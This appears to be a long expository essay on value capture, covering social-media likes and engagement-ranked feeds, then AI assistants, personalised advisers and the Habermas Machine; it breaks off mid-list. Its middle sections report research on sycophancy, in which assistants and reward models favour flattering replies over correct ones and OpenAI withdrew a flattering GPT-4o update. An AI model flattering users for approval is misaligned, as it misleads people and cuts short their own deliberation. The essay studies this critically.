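A like count also shows how many people liked a post but not how much it meant to them. Nguyen sometimes says things in class that he expects to matter to only one or two students, and is content if they do. On Twitter, a remark that changed two people's lives would get two likes, while a joke that mildly amused 500 people would get 500. He compares this with the critic Matt Strohl's complaint that Rotten Tomatoes gives 100% to a film that every critic finds slightly better than average, and 50% to one that half of them find brilliant and half baffling.

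Nguyen's remaining answer would hold even if every like perfectly expressed what the person who gave it cared about. If all posters chase the highest total of likes, they will all try to please the same mixed audience, whereas before they had different aims. He asks readers to imagine every artist trying to satisfy as many other artists as possible.

A poster could try to use likes as a controlled proxy, as a runner uses weekly mileage. Nguyen thinks Twitter makes this difficult because the counts are always in view and users can't change what they measure. He seems right about the displayed numbers, but a poster can still keep a private standard, such as whether anyone she respects replied.

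Some people may treat Twitter as a game, saying whatever earns points and forgetting about the points when they log off. Their values wouldn't change, so they wouldn't be captured. But Nguyen points out that their readers take them to be sincere. Card players all know that bluffing is part of the game, whereas someone who reads an outrageous political claim on Twitter usually assumes that its author believes it.

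Browning and Adams (2023) dispute Nguyen's account in *Why Twitter does not gamify communication*. In any case, his claim covers only people who adopt Twitter's scores, and he doesn't estimate how many do. People who joined Twitter for attention lose less, although he thinks the counts may still change how they understand popularity.

### Do likes change what people post?

Two studies from 2021 measured how people respond to likes on their posts. *How social learning amplifies moral outrage expression in online social networks* (Brady, McLoughlin and colleagues, 2021) used 12.7 million tweets by 7,331 people. About half of them had tweeted about Brett Kavanaugh's confirmation to the US Supreme Court, and the rest about United Airlines forcibly removing a passenger from a plane. The researchers trained software to recognise moral outrage, then checked whether people expressed more of it after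 their earlier outrage had earned likes and shares.

People whose outraged tweets got more likes and shares than usual went on to express slightly more outrage. Someone who usually got 5 likes and shares per tweet, and who got 10 for an outraged one, would be expected to express 2–3% more outrage on the next day she tweeted. The estimate adjusts for how much she tweeted, how much outrage she had expressed that week, and how her other tweets had done. The effect was weaker for people who had been tweeting longer, perhaps because they had already learned what their followers liked. It was also weaker for people in politically extreme networks, who could see how much outrage was normal by reading their feeds.

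The tweets alone couldn't show that likes caused the change, so Brady and colleagues ran two experiments with 120 people each. Participants scrolled through a mock feed that was either mostly outraged or entirely neutral, then chose 30 times between an outraged and a neutral tweet to post. In the first experiment, outraged tweets earned more likes on average. Among people who had seen the neutral feed, the odds of choosing outrage rose by about 10% with each choice. In the second experiment, people who had seen the neutral feed got more likes for neutral tweets and learned to post more of them. People therefore learn to post whatever the audience rewards, whether or not it expresses outrage.

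These experiments can't show whether likes changed anyone's values, because the researchers gave participants an incentive to get as many likes as possible. Brady and colleagues also stress that they measured expressions of outrage and couldn't measure the emotion, and that social media may separate the two. A man who writes furious posts without feeling angry, because they do well, is responding to an incentive, but if he decides that a thoughtful post was bad because it got only three likes, that is much closer to capture.

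Readers seem to overestimate the outrage behind such posts. In a follow-up, *Overperception of moral outrage in online social networks*, Brady, Luo and colleagues asked people how outraged they had been when they tweeted, and asked others to judge the same tweets. The observers consistently inferred more outrage than the posters reported. If posters learn what is normal from their feeds, they may be copying a level of anger that few people feel.

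The other study looked at how often people post. Lindström, Bellander and colleagues (2021), in *A computational reward learning account of social media engagement*, borrowed a theory from experiments with rats, which press a lever more often when it delivers more food. Each press takes effort, but the rat gets no food while it waits. When the average reward rises, the rat misses more food by waiting, so it should wait less. The researchers tested whether people respond to likes in the same way, using over a million posts by more than 4,000 people on Instagram and three discussion forums.

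On Instagram, people waited about 18% less time, or some 8 hours less, between posts when they had recently been getting many likes than when they had been getting few. On forums about men's fashion, women's fashion and gardening, the gap between posts was 8%, 16% and 18% shorter, respectively. In a 25-minute experiment, 176 people could post memes whenever they wanted, and halfway through, the researchers changed how many likes they got. The average gap between posts was 10.9% longer when each post earned 0 to 9 likes than when it earned 10 to 19.

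The effect of likes varied a good deal between people. For about 30% of the Instagram users, a model in which likes made no difference explained the timing of posts better than one in which they did. People with more followers seemed to get less out of each like.

The forum results show how hard it is to infer capture from behaviour. Suppose a gardener posts a picture of her roses, gets 40 likes, and then posts her dahlias a day earlier than she would have. Likes may have become her measure of a good garden. But if she joined the forum to share her garden with people who would enjoy it, the likes are evidence that they did. Researchers could learn more by hiding the counts and asking her which of last year's pictures she was proudest of. If she said she couldn't tell without the numbers, that would be good evidence of application capture.

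### How a feed chooses what people read

To build an engagement-ranked feed, software collects posts that a reader could see, perhaps from friends, groups and strangers. For each post, it uses her past behaviour and that of similar people to estimate how likely she is to like it, comment on it or share it. It multiplies each probability by a weight the company has chosen, adds up the results, and puts the posts with the highest totals at the top. Whatever she does next becomes data for later estimates.

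The ranking depends heavily on the weights. According to documents that the Wall Street Journal reported on in 2021, Facebook at one point gave a like 1 point, an emoji reaction 5 and a substantial comment 30. The table applies those weights to two posts with invented probabilities.

| | Friend's holiday photo | Angry post about a local school |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a like (1 point) | 30% | 5% |
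| Chance of an emoji reaction (5 points) | 2% | 6% |
| Chance of a substantial comment (30 points) | 1% | 4% |
| Expected points | 0.70 | 1.55 |

The reader is about twice as likely to respond to the photo, but the feed ranks the angry post first. The formula also gives a comment the same 30 points whether it thanks the author or calls her a liar.

### Longer sessions that are worth less

Companies have often assumed that people who use a product more must like it more. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) compare these companies to a party host who sees that a guest has finished the potato chips and refills the bowl. The guest may have loved the chips, or may be hoping that someone will take the bowl away.

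In their model, a reader has an impulsive side and a thoughtful side. If a post hooks the impulsive side, she goes on to the next one without thinking. Otherwise the thoughtful side decides whether to stay. The thoughtful side also decides whether to open the app at all, and the researchers count its preferences as what she really wants.

Her session has two phases. At first she gets something out of the posts. Each is worth v to her, each costs her W in time she could have spent on something else, and after each one there is a probability q that she still wants more. This phase lasts 1/(1 − q) posts on average. Once she has had enough, the posts are worth nothing to her, but she can't leave until one fails to hook her. If each post hooks her with probability p, she sees another p/(1 − p) posts on average. So:

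- expected posts viewed = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)
- expected value of the session = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

Suppose v is 2, W is 1 and q is 0.8. She will want about five posts and gain 1 from each. The table shows what happens as the company makes its posts harder to put down.

| Chance that a post hooks her | Posts viewed | Value of the session to her |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5 | 5 |
| 50% | 6 | 4 |
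| 75% | 8 | 2 |
| 83.3% | 10 | 0 |
| 90% | 0 | 0 |

In the last row, a visit would leave her worse off by 4, so she stays away and deletes her account. The company sees its most active user's engagement double and then disappear, and it may not know why.

Suppose the company had instead made its posts more interesting, raising q to 0.875 with no hooking. She would again view 8 posts, but the session would be worth 8 to her instead of 2. A company that measured only the length of her visits couldn't tell these cases apart.

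Making posts harder to put down isn't always bad, since the same changes may also make them better. If posts that hook her half the time were worth 2.4 each instead of 2, her session would be worth 6, more than the 5 she started with. Kleinberg and colleagues show that in a case like this, her benefit rises and then falls as posts get harder to put down, and is zero where engagement is highest.

The model describes compulsion rather than value capture. The reader's thoughtful side keeps the same standard however strong the pull of the next post, so she eventually quits. A captured reader would stay because she would judge how well informed she was by how many posts she had seen.

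### When the feed changes the reader

A feed may also alter what people want. Carroll and colleagues simulated this in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022). They compared a recommender trained only for engagement with one also penalized for shifting its users' preferences. They scored each by the preferences its simulated users ended up with, those they started with, and those they would have developed from random recommendations.

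| Preferences used to judge the feed | Engagement only | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Those the users ended up with | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Those the users started with | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Those they would have developed with random recommendations | −1.09 | 4.57 |

If the company surveyed its users at the end, they would rate the recommender trained only for engagement far above the others, even though its recommendations were worthless by the standards they held at the start. The pill that makes a climber love step counts raises the same problem.

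The researchers gave the simulated users preferences that recommendations could change, so the result shows what could happen and how a company might guard against it, but not how often it happens. The change is also better described as value drift steered by a company's software than as value capture, because a man whose feed has slowly led him to prefer conspiracy videos hasn't adopted anyone's explicit statement of a value.

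Research on real feeds gives mixed evidence of value capture. In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Smitha Milli and colleagues (2025) surveyed Twitter users in February 2023 about posts that the ranking algorithm had chosen for them and posts they would have seen in chronological order. The algorithm showed them more emotional posts and more hostility towards political opponents, and users said these posts made them feel worse about the other side. They did not prefer the political posts it had picked, which is evidence that the feed had not replaced their own standards.

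Feeds can shift people's attitudes. In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues (2025) used a browser extension to reorder the X feeds of about 1,250 Americans during the 2024 presidential campaign. After ten days, people who had seen less partisan hostility felt about 2 points warmer towards the other party on a 100-point scale.

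*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Germain Gauthier and colleagues, 2026) reports a 2023 experiment that assigned users to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for seven weeks. People who moved to the algorithmic feed became somewhat more conservative in their political opinions, but moving people off it did not have the opposite effect. One likely reason is that the algorithm had led people to follow conservative activists, and they kept following them afterwards. A feed can therefore keep affecting people after they stop using it, but a change in political opinion is different from a change in what a person thinks makes an hour well spent.

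### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

Companies see explicit numbers every day, which makes them better candidates for capture than readers. But they have also changed those numbers when they saw them fail. Early recommenders ranked items by how likely people were to click on them, which rewarded misleading headlines. Stray, Vendrov and colleagues (2021) recount in *What are you optimizing for?* that Yahoo and Facebook then began to count how long people stayed on a page after clicking. Later, Facebook and others trained software on examples of clickbait that people had labelled. In these cases the companies used a proxy in a controlled way, although the researchers warn that one fix can cause another problem. Ranking by time spent, for example, may reduce clickbait but make the product more addictive.

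Google was less cautious in 2012, when it wrote that if people were watching more YouTube, "it signals to us that they're happier" with what they had found. Thomas and Uminsky cite Guillaume Chaslot, a former YouTube engineer, who says relying on watch time rewarded conspiracy theories, because viewers who believe the rest of the media is lying keep watching YouTube.

Facebook is the best-documented case. During 2017, its users watched more video but commented and posted less. In January 2018, Mark Zuckerberg announced that he was changing his product teams' goal from helping people find relevant content to helping them have more "meaningful social interactions". He cited research suggesting that contact with people we care about is good for us and that passive watching may not be. He also said he expected people to spend less time on Facebook. Stray and colleagues describe the new measure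 as an explicit proxy for well-being.

To rank posts by meaningful interaction, Facebook had to turn it into something software could count, so it assigned points to likes, reactions and comments. According to the Wall Street Journal, the company's own researchers soon found that publishers and political parties were posting more outrage because it earned more comments and shares. One Polish party's social media team estimated that its posts had gone from half negative to 80% negative. Some parties complained to Facebook about this incentive even as they responded to it, much as law school deans chased rankings they despised.

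It is less clear what happened to Facebook's own values. Its researchers proposed changes to reduce the harm, but the Journal quotes an internal note from 2020 saying that the company wouldn't launch a change if there was a "material tradeoff" with the interactions metric. If Facebook was using the metric to promote well-being, evidence that a change would make people better off should have counted in favour of the change even if it lowered the score. Treating a lower score as decisive looks like application capture. But comments and replies also bring people back to a site that sells advertising, so managers who cared only about revenue would have made the same decision.

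Some people at Facebook were still judging the metric by other standards. In 2020 the company stopped using part of the formula to rank posts about politics and health. That September it cut the weight of the angry-face reaction, once worth five likes, to zero. The Washington Post reported that users then saw less misinformation and violent content and were just as active as before. Value capture may therefore affect some departments of a large company and not others.

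A proper review would have compared the metric with users' well-being. Stray and colleagues note that, as of their paper, Facebook had published no information about whether the 2018 change made its users better off.

Journalists face similar pressure from clicks, but they don't all respond alike. Angèle Christin (2018), in *Counting Clicks*, compared a news site in New York with one in Paris. The American writers mostly left the traffic figures to their editors. The French journalists criticised the figures more but also followed them more closely, partly because they saw traffic as a sign of whether they mattered to the public.

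### What happened when platforms tried something else

Instagram began testing hidden like counts in 2019, and in 2021 it let everyone choose whether to hide them. The company said some people found this helpful and others found it annoying, because they used the counts to see what was popular. The New York Times, citing internal documents, reported that hiding likes hadn't eased teenagers' social anxieties and that people interacted with fewer posts and advertisements. This is discouraging, though people can be captured by like counts without feeling anxious. Making the change optional also limits its effect, because the people most likely to hide their counts are those who already suspect they care too much about them.

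Platforms could instead rank posts by what people say they want. When Milli and colleagues simulated this, the selected posts were less angry and less hostile to political opponents, but may also have contained more of what people already agreed with. A reader who asks for a pleasant feed may become less likely to meet an argument that would change her mind. Such a system also needs users to say what they want. Kleinberg and colleagues point out that even an independent browser plug-in built purely to help people would have to rely on engagement if it knew only what they clicked.

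The quality of those answers probably depends on how the company asks. A thumbs-up given mid-session is just another quick reaction. Stray and colleagues suggest showing people a summary of what they saw over the past month, giving them time to think about it, and then asking how well it matched their goals. This would be closer to value deliberation than anything a feed usually asks for. It would help people who scroll compulsively more than people whose values have been captured, since a poster who judges her month by new followers would rate a month of chasing them highly.

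Buttons that let users correct their recommendations have often done little. *Does This Button Work?* (Mozilla, 2022) tested YouTube's controls using data from more than 20,000 volunteers. Pressing "not interested" prevented only 11% of unwanted recommendations, and "don't recommend channel", the most effective option, prevented 43%. A chronological feed is a simpler alternative, but it has drawbacks. In an experiment during the 2020 US election, Facebook and Instagram users who got one spent much less time on the platforms and saw more posts from untrustworthy sources, while their political attitudes hardly changed over three months.

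Lawmakers have focused mostly on compulsive use and on children. Since 2023, the European Union's Digital Services Act has required the largest platforms to offer at least one feed that isn't based on profiling the user. In February 2026, the European Commission preliminarily found that TikTok had broken the same law through its addictive design, including endless scrolling and autoplay.

California went further in 2024 with a law that restricts personalised feeds for minors unless their parents consent. The law also required platforms to hide like counts from minors by default, and is one of the few aimed at the score itself. In September 2025 a federal appeals court let most of the law stand for the time being but blocked the rule on like counts. The judges held that singling out likes restricted the content of speech, and that the state had less restrictive ways to protect children, such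 as encouraging them to use existing settings that hide the counts.

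## AI assistants that set goals and give advice

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on large language models, programs that learn to produce text from huge amounts of it. Someone who asks an assistant whether to take a better-paid job in another city gets a few paragraphs, not a score. This advice could still crowd out value deliberation, even though value capture may seem unlikely without a score. A company may have trained its assistant to win users' approval, so that it agrees with whatever they already think. An assistant may turn a vague aim into targets that are easy to check. Its advice may also favour the same few values across conversations.

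### Training on approval

A model that has only learned from text may continue a question in many ways, some of them useless. To make it more helpful, companies commonly show people two replies to the same request and ask which is better. They then train a second program, called a reward model, to give each reply a score that predicts these choices. If two replies have scores a and b, the standard formula for the chance that a person prefers the first is:

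1 / (1 + e^−(a − b))

Equal scores give a 50% chance, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two gives 88%. The company then adjusts the language model so that its replies earn higher scores.

The score is a proxy for how good a reply is, and it mostly reflects what people think just after reading the reply, before they can know whether its advice will look wise in a year. People also like being agreed with. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, found that both people and reward models sometimes preferred a well-written flattering reply to a correct one.

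In late April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because it flattered people and agreed with them too readily. The company explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this, together with other changes, had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check. Before the release, test scores were good and users who tried the update seemed to like it, but some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway, and later called this the wrong decision.

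The testers judged the model by a richer standard than the ratings, but OpenAI gave the ratings more weight. It reversed the decision within days, so this looks more like a lapse in the controlled use of a proxy than value capture.

An assistant that flatters users can cut their deliberation short, though this isn't value capture, because the assistant supplies no value of its own. Suppose a woman half suspects that she wants a job in another city only for its status. A good friend might ask what her evenings there would be like. An assistant that praises her ambition makes it easier for her to stop thinking about that suspicion.

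Some evidence suggests that people like overly agreeable assistants even when these make them less willing to reconsider. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng et al., 2025) reports two experiments with 1,604 people. Those who discussed a personal conflict with an overly agreeable assistant became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its replies as better and trusted it more. A company that relied on such ratings would have trouble detecting the harm.

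### From a vague aim to a target

Suppose a man tells an assistant that he wants to be a better father. It suggests that he read to his daughter for 20 minutes every night and offers to keep track. Six months later he hasn't missed a night, and he concludes that he has become a better father. But his daughter has lost interest in bedtime stories and wishes he would watch her play football. This would be application capture, as when an academic judges her work by citations.

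His target is easier to change than a Fitbit's, though. If he said the target no longer suited his daughter, the assistant could suggest another in seconds. But he would first have to notice that it no longer suited her, and a message congratulating him on 180 nights in a row won't help him notice.

The assistant might instead give him a target in words, such as being present and patient with his daughter. Even without a number, this could still be value capture if he adopts the target unchanged and it comes to dominate how he thinks about being a father. Words make this less likely because he has to interpret them. When he asks himself whether sitting beside her with his phone counts as being present, he is deliberating to some extent about what he values.

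He could hand over that part too, by describing his day to the assistant every evening and asking whether he was present enough. Then he no longer judges this for himself. This seems to be application capture without a number, even though the assistant reinterprets the standard every night rather than keeping it fixed, because the definition concerns whether he adapts the value to his own case, and he doesn't.

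### Which values the advice favours

An assistant can also influence people through the options it recommends. *Growth First, Care Second?* (Chen, Choi and colleagues, 2026) studied this using 5,728 dilemmas that people had posted on four Reddit advice forums. Each dilemma had two options, and the researchers used GPT-4o to name the main value behind each option. In one case, a person could move to a city for fulfilment or stay in a small town for stability. The researchers sorted the resulting 2,288 values into four groups: exploration and growth, security and stability, achievement and impact, and benevolence and connection.

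They then had GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Gemini-2.5-Flash choose an option in every dilemma. For each pair of groups, they calculated how often a model chose one over the other when the two conflicted, then averaged these rates to score each group. All three models consistently favoured exploration and growth over benevolence and connection. About 92.5% of the choices stayed the same when the researchers reversed the order of the options.

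These scores compare values with one another, not models with people, so human advisers might lean the same way. The models also had to pick an option without explaining it, whereas an assistant in ordinary use can discuss both sides. Still, models from three companies share a tendency, which could matter if millions of people ask them for advice.

Suppose a woman consults an AI assistant for years and gradually comes to put her career ahead of her friends. This is value drift, like the case of the man whose feed leads him towards conspiracy videos. It would become value capture if she adopted a formula from the assistant, such as "always choose growth", and applied it to her friendships without asking whether it suited them.

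### A shift that lasted minutes

A change in people's values is harder to show than a tendency in a model's choices. In *Deflecting the Value Compass*, Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026) ran a preregistered experiment with 200 American adults. Each participant read three real dilemmas, including one person's choice between a better-paid job elsewhere and the city their partner preferred. After each one, participants wrote at least 30 words of advice and filled in a questionnaire about their own values.

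The conditions differed only at the second dilemma. Before giving advice, 150 people discussed it with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for up to ten minutes or five messages. The researchers told the models to act as a thinking partner and not to recommend anything or argue for any value. The other 50 people read a fixed AI-written summary of the considerations and couldn't reply to it.

In the questionnaire, participants read short descriptions of people and rated how much each was like them on a scale from 1 to 6. The researchers averaged seven items about personal interests, such as achievement and independence, and subtracted the average of ten items about other people and the social order. Compared with people who only read the summary, this score rose by 0.43 points in the ChatGPT group, 0.38 in the Claude group and 0.31 in the Gemini group. A participant who rated three of the seven personal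 items one step higher and changed nothing else would raise their score by 0.43. By the usual standards these are small to medium effects, about as large as those in experiments designed to change people's values.

Most of the rise came from items about success and power, and participants' raw ratings of concern for others hardly changed. By the third dilemma, which everyone did without AI, the differences from the control group had shrunk to between −0.06 and 0.08, and none was statistically significant. The median session took less than half an hour, so the shift faded within minutes.

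Even a brief shift could matter if it comes while someone is making a decision. But the researchers didn't score which option participants recommended, so the experiment can't show that their advice became more self-interested. The groups that talked with an assistant spent about four minutes longer on the second dilemma, and some of the effect may come from the extra time or effort. Rahman and colleagues conjecture that the models passed on values common in the Western societies where companies develop them. Participants did reuse words and ideas from their own conversations, but those who reused more did not shift more.

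Participants' opinions of the assistants didn't predict who shifted either, so a company that surveyed its users about the quality of the advice would not have detected the shift.

### Moving together and becoming alike

People can all move in the same direction without becoming more alike, and this is roughly what happened in the experiment. Participants who had talked with an assistant shifted towards personal interests, but the researchers did not detect that they had come to rank their values more similarly. Their advice did not become more alike either; it depended heavily on the dilemma and hardly at all on which assistant they had used.

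In *Does Writing with Language Models Reduce Content Diversity?*, Padmakumar and He (2024) had people write argumentative essays alone, with GPT-3, or with InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained on people's preferences. Essays written with InstructGPT resembled one another more and covered a narrower range of points, while GPT-3 had no such effect. The difference came mainly from the text that InstructGPT supplied, and the parts people wrote themselves stayed as varied as before.

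That is mildly reassuring about the writers' own thinking, but readers see the whole essay. If most of the arguments people read come from a few models, they will meet fewer considerations that might lead them to rethink their values, even if no single conversation has changed anyone.

### What might last

A small effect could build up over many conversations. Suppose each conversation left a lasting shift of 0.02 points, far too small to detect in an experiment with 200 people. If these shifts added up, 20 conversations would leave a change about as large as the temporary shift. But each shift might fade completely, or people might learn to discount the advice. Finding out would require a study of repeated use.

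Some effects do last longer. Rahman and colleagues cite an experiment by Teng and colleagues in which researchers instructed a chatbot to change people's moral judgements. Five minutes of conversation shifted those judgements for two weeks, while neutral chats changed nothing. They also cite a 30-minute exercise, without AI, designed to make people care more about others, which still had an effect four weeks later. Both were deliberate attempts at persuasion, so they show that the effects of short interventions can last, but not that the effects of ordinary advice do.

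Evidence from real conversations is harder to interpret. For *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Sharma, McCain and colleagues used software to classify about 1.5 million Claude conversations from a week in December 2025. Some of the researchers work at Anthropic, which makes Claude. They looked for conversations that might distort a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions, for example because Claude told the user what to prioritise in a relationship and the user accepted it. They found a severe risk of distorted value judgements in about 1 in 2,100 conversations, and milder risks were much more common. Users tended to rate risky conversations more favourably than others.

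Even a rare problem affects many people when so many use these assistants. But the software analyzed only the conversation, so its results don't show whether a user who accepted a verdict on her boyfriend one evening had changed her mind by the weekend. To show value capture, researchers would need to find that she had adopted an explicit standard from Claude, and that months later it still dominated how she judged her relationships.

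### Is an unnoticed shift a wrong in itself?

Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez (2025), in *Autonomy by Design*, worry about unnoticed changes in people's values. They argue that a change is authentic only if the person could in principle become aware of it, because otherwise she can't judge whether it fits her deepest commitments. They think AI assistants can cause changes that fail this condition, and that these may accumulate.

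In an experiment by Jakesch and colleagues, people wrote about social media with an AI writing assistant that was secretly biased for or against it. Their posts and the opinions they later reported leaned toward the assistant's view. Only 10% noticed the bias when it matched their existing opinion, and 30% noticed when it didn't. In an experiment by Vicente and Matute, people classified medical images with help from a biased system and kept making its errors after they lost access to it.

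These findings concern an opinion and a visual judgement, neither of which is quite a value. Both experiments tested people only shortly afterwards. People who fail to notice an influence may still be able to notice it. If someone had told Jakesch's participants about the bias, many could presumably have reconsidered what they had written. The stated condition for authenticity may therefore be so easy to meet that it does not support the worry.

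Aboodi sees no problem here separate from manipulation. *Inauthentic Value Shifts* also reports Aboodi's further objection that the concern with autonomy and authenticity is peculiar to Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic societies. This objection is awkward for Buijsman and colleagues, who think people outside those societies are especially at risk because language models tend to express Western values. Someone in a culture that cares little about authenticity could still object to losing her community's values, but she might describe this as a loss of loyalty or tradition.

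The thinking-partner experiment helps to separate the two positions. The researchers told the models not to advocate any value, so it is hard to say who was manipulating the participants. If the shift had lasted, Buijsman and colleagues could have called it inauthentic, whereas Aboodi would apparently have had no objection. Writing about social media feeds and advertising, Graff (2025) similarly argues in *The Right to One's Own Reasons* that standard accounts of manipulation require a manipulative intention or attitude, which is missing in many cases of algorithmic influence. Aboodi could reply with a broader account on which carelessness is enough. A company that knew its assistant favoured career over friendship, and did nothing about it, might then count as manipulating its users.

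Nguyen's tailoring argument gives grounds to object without settling this dispute. If a woman's friendships matter more to her happiness than her assistant's advice implies, the advice will serve her badly whether or not anyone manipulated her. The argument also explains why some unnoticed changes are harmless. She may have picked up her patience from a colleague without realising it and be better off as a result.

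### An adviser built around one person

If general-purpose assistants lean towards certain values, one remedy would be an adviser that learns each user's own. Lang (2025), in *Dropping Anchor or Chasing the Horizon?*, proposes an adviser that would learn about its user from interviews and perhaps from her online activity or wearable devices, then build two models, one of who she is now and one of who she wants to be. If she asked whether to eat the meat that a generous host had cooked for her, it would look for the answer most likely to bring her closer to the person she wants to be.

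People change their minds about who they want to be. Suppose a user set out to become a vegetarian but has eaten meat several times this month. She may have given in to temptation, or she may have stopped believing that avoiding meat matters. An adviser that "drops anchor" would hold her to her original aim, while one that "chases the horizon" would adopt whatever she wants now. Lang calls the choice between them the Anchoring Problem.

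Both extremes could interfere with value deliberation. An adviser that never revised its record of her values would treat her first description as final, which is a form of value collapse even though the words were her own. One that revised the record at every apparent change might mistake a passing mood for a new aspiration, or record a change that it had caused. If it had updated just after the conversations in the thinking-partner experiment, it would have recorded a greater interest in personal success that was gone minutes later.

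Lang proposes that the adviser reason with the user. It would point out gaps between what she says she values, what she hopes to value and what she does, and discuss with her whether she had lapsed or changed her mind. It would accept a sharp change of course only for a good reason, such as an experience that had transformed her outlook. This comes close to the controlled use of a proxy, since the user keeps reviewing the adviser's picture of her.

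Matthieu Queloz (2025), in *Dropping Anchor in Rough Seas*, objects that the adviser and the user don't have equal power in this discussion. In a passage that Lang quotes, he imagines the adviser telling a user "you felt differently on these 132 prior occasions". The adviser might be wrong about what she values now, but she would find it hard to argue with such a complete record. Queloz also fears that whoever controls the adviser could use it to manipulate her, and that it might treat injustices as matters of self-improvement. For example, an underpaid worker might get advice on resilience when she needs a union.

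Lang (2026) replies in *Assessing the Risk of Domination and Depoliticized Aspiration with Personalized AI Advisors* that strong evidence should be hard to resist. If 30 friends and relatives told a user that her current view was out of character, or if she found the same pattern in her own diary, she ought to take it seriously. He adds that a truly personalised adviser would take in information only from its user, so outsiders could not steer it. On politics, he says that a user who cares about injustice would get an adviser that helps her think about it.

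The comparison with 30 friends is weaker than it looks because the friends would have watched her from different positions and could correct one another, whereas one system would have chosen and interpreted all 132 occasions. A long record is also least reliable when someone's values have just changed. When Nguyen stopped chasing difficulty ratings and began to climb for elegance, his first elegant climb did not fit the previous five years of evidence. Lang's adviser is supposed to allow for such changes, but whether it can depends on how well it distinguishes growth from a lapse.

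Lang concedes that making companies or governments follow his design is a separate and difficult matter. He agrees with Queloz that preventing domination should come before helping people to fulfil their aspirations, and that the public should be able to contest the norms behind such advisers. They still disagree about civic duties. Queloz wants some burdens of citizenship to be beyond personalisation, while Lang thinks an adviser that pressed them on an unwilling user would no longer be personalised. (An assistant that votes or deliberates for a citizen raises the issue more sharply.)

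The reply about outside influence also leaves out how the underlying model was trained. A company could restrict an AI adviser to one woman's diary and conversations but still have trained the model on strangers' approval. The model's learned bias toward growth over connection would then affect how it interpreted her diary.

### The trouble with being obeyed

Lang and Queloz worry about advisers that influence their users too much, while Rini (2023), in the draft *A Talking Cure for Autonomy Traps*, worries about chatbots that give in too easily. She draws on the psychologist Jean Piaget, who watched Swiss children playing marbles and noticed that those who helped make the rules followed them much better than younger children, who saw the rules as orders from above. Piaget concluded that people learn to govern themselves by giving one another reasons and working out rules together.

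Rini thinks this also explains why giving orders harms the person who gives them. A parent who never has to justify a rule to a child can act on any impulse, and may gradually get worse at examining her own reasons. Good parents avoid this by letting their children argue back more as they grow up. A chatbot resembles a person enough for people to fall into the same habit, but it never grows up, and companies have commercial reasons to keep it compliant. She therefore calls chatbots autonomy traps. As a remedy, she proposes that people treat chatbots as if they were autonomous persons, even though she believes they have no minds.

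The trap differs from value capture because the user doesn't adopt anyone else's value. If Rini is right, though, it weakens the habit that protects people from capture. Someone who is used to not explaining herself may be less likely to ask whether a target still makes sense. Rini's argument requires that people treat an assistant more like a child than a calculator, since nobody loses self-control by giving orders to a calculator. The draft supports the argument with an analogy and a theory of child development, not measurements of chatbot users. The results on overly agreeable assistants lend it some support, because people became less willing to make amends after talking with one.

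### Putting values into words

There is also a good case that assistants could help people work out what they value. Unlike an institution, an assistant talking to one person doesn't have to combine that person's answers with anyone else's. A woman could tell it that paddling across a lake restores her in a way the gym never does, and a month later it could ask whether she still feels that way. Developers have already built similar systems, including Reflecti-Mate, which Rahman and colleagues say asks people questions about personal decisions without telling them what to do.

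*AI and My Values* (Yun, Su and Wang, 2026) tested how well a model could describe people's values back to them. Twenty people chatted with Day, a friendly bot running on Claude Sonnet 4, over an average of 24 days. The bot's instructions didn't mention values, and participants talked about their jobs, hobbies and worries. The researchers then used AI to turn each person's messages into a map of topics, with evidence from the chats and an interpretation of what each topic meant to that person.

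Many participants learned something from the map. One said that it had "made connections that I didn't realize could be made". Another liked that it described what isolation meant in his own life instead of giving a generic account. On average, participants rated the map's accuracy in representing their values 3.95 out of 5. A model also used their chat history to answer personal questions on their behalf. Participants rated its answers 4.83 out of 6 for being like them, compared with 2.27 for a version designed to be their opposite.

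Participants also noticed what the system missed. One woman pointed out that if she kept talking about her job, the system would capture only that part of her. Another participant compared the map to the moon, since people on Earth see only one side of it. A man who had mostly discussed schoolwork found that the system ranked technology and mathematics above subjects he had never mentioned. Seventeen of the 20 participants worried about companies using the technology to build profiles of people's values.

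The researchers also had the model fill in a standard values questionnaire for each participant and charted the scores. Participants compared this chart with one based on their own answers, without knowing which was which, and 15 of the 20 preferred their own. The model tended to overestimate how much they valued independence and underestimate how much they valued tradition. Someone who accepted its chart as accurate might therefore become a little more independent and a little less traditional.

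The charts also reduce everyone to scores on the same 19 values, so they lose much of what participants liked about the maps. An assistant designed to help people deliberate about their values would do better to keep their own words and let them argue with its interpretation.

The researchers recruited the participants, mostly in their early twenties, through their own networks. By the end, 13 were convinced that AI can understand human values, but Yun and colleagues stress that they measured people's impressions, which a persuasive explanation can sway. Recognising oneself in a description is also different from developing richer values. To test whether people's values become richer, researchers could ask them what they care about before they use such an assistant and again several weeks after they stop, when any temporary shift has had time to fade.

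## AI arbiters that write a group's common position

An AI arbiter drafts, ranks or selects a group's common position from its members' views. An assistant that helps one person describe her values can keep her own words, but a group that wants to act together usually needs a single text that all its members can accept. The best-known arbiter is the Habermas Machine, which a team led by Google DeepMind described in October 2024 and named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. He proposed that people who reason together under ideal conditions will agree.

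### How the Habermas Machine works

Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested the machine on small groups, usually of five people. They discussed questions such as whether Britain should lower the voting age to 16. Each round took about 15 minutes:

1. Each member privately writes an opinion, on average 65 words long.
2. A language model reads all the opinions and drafts 16 possible group statements.
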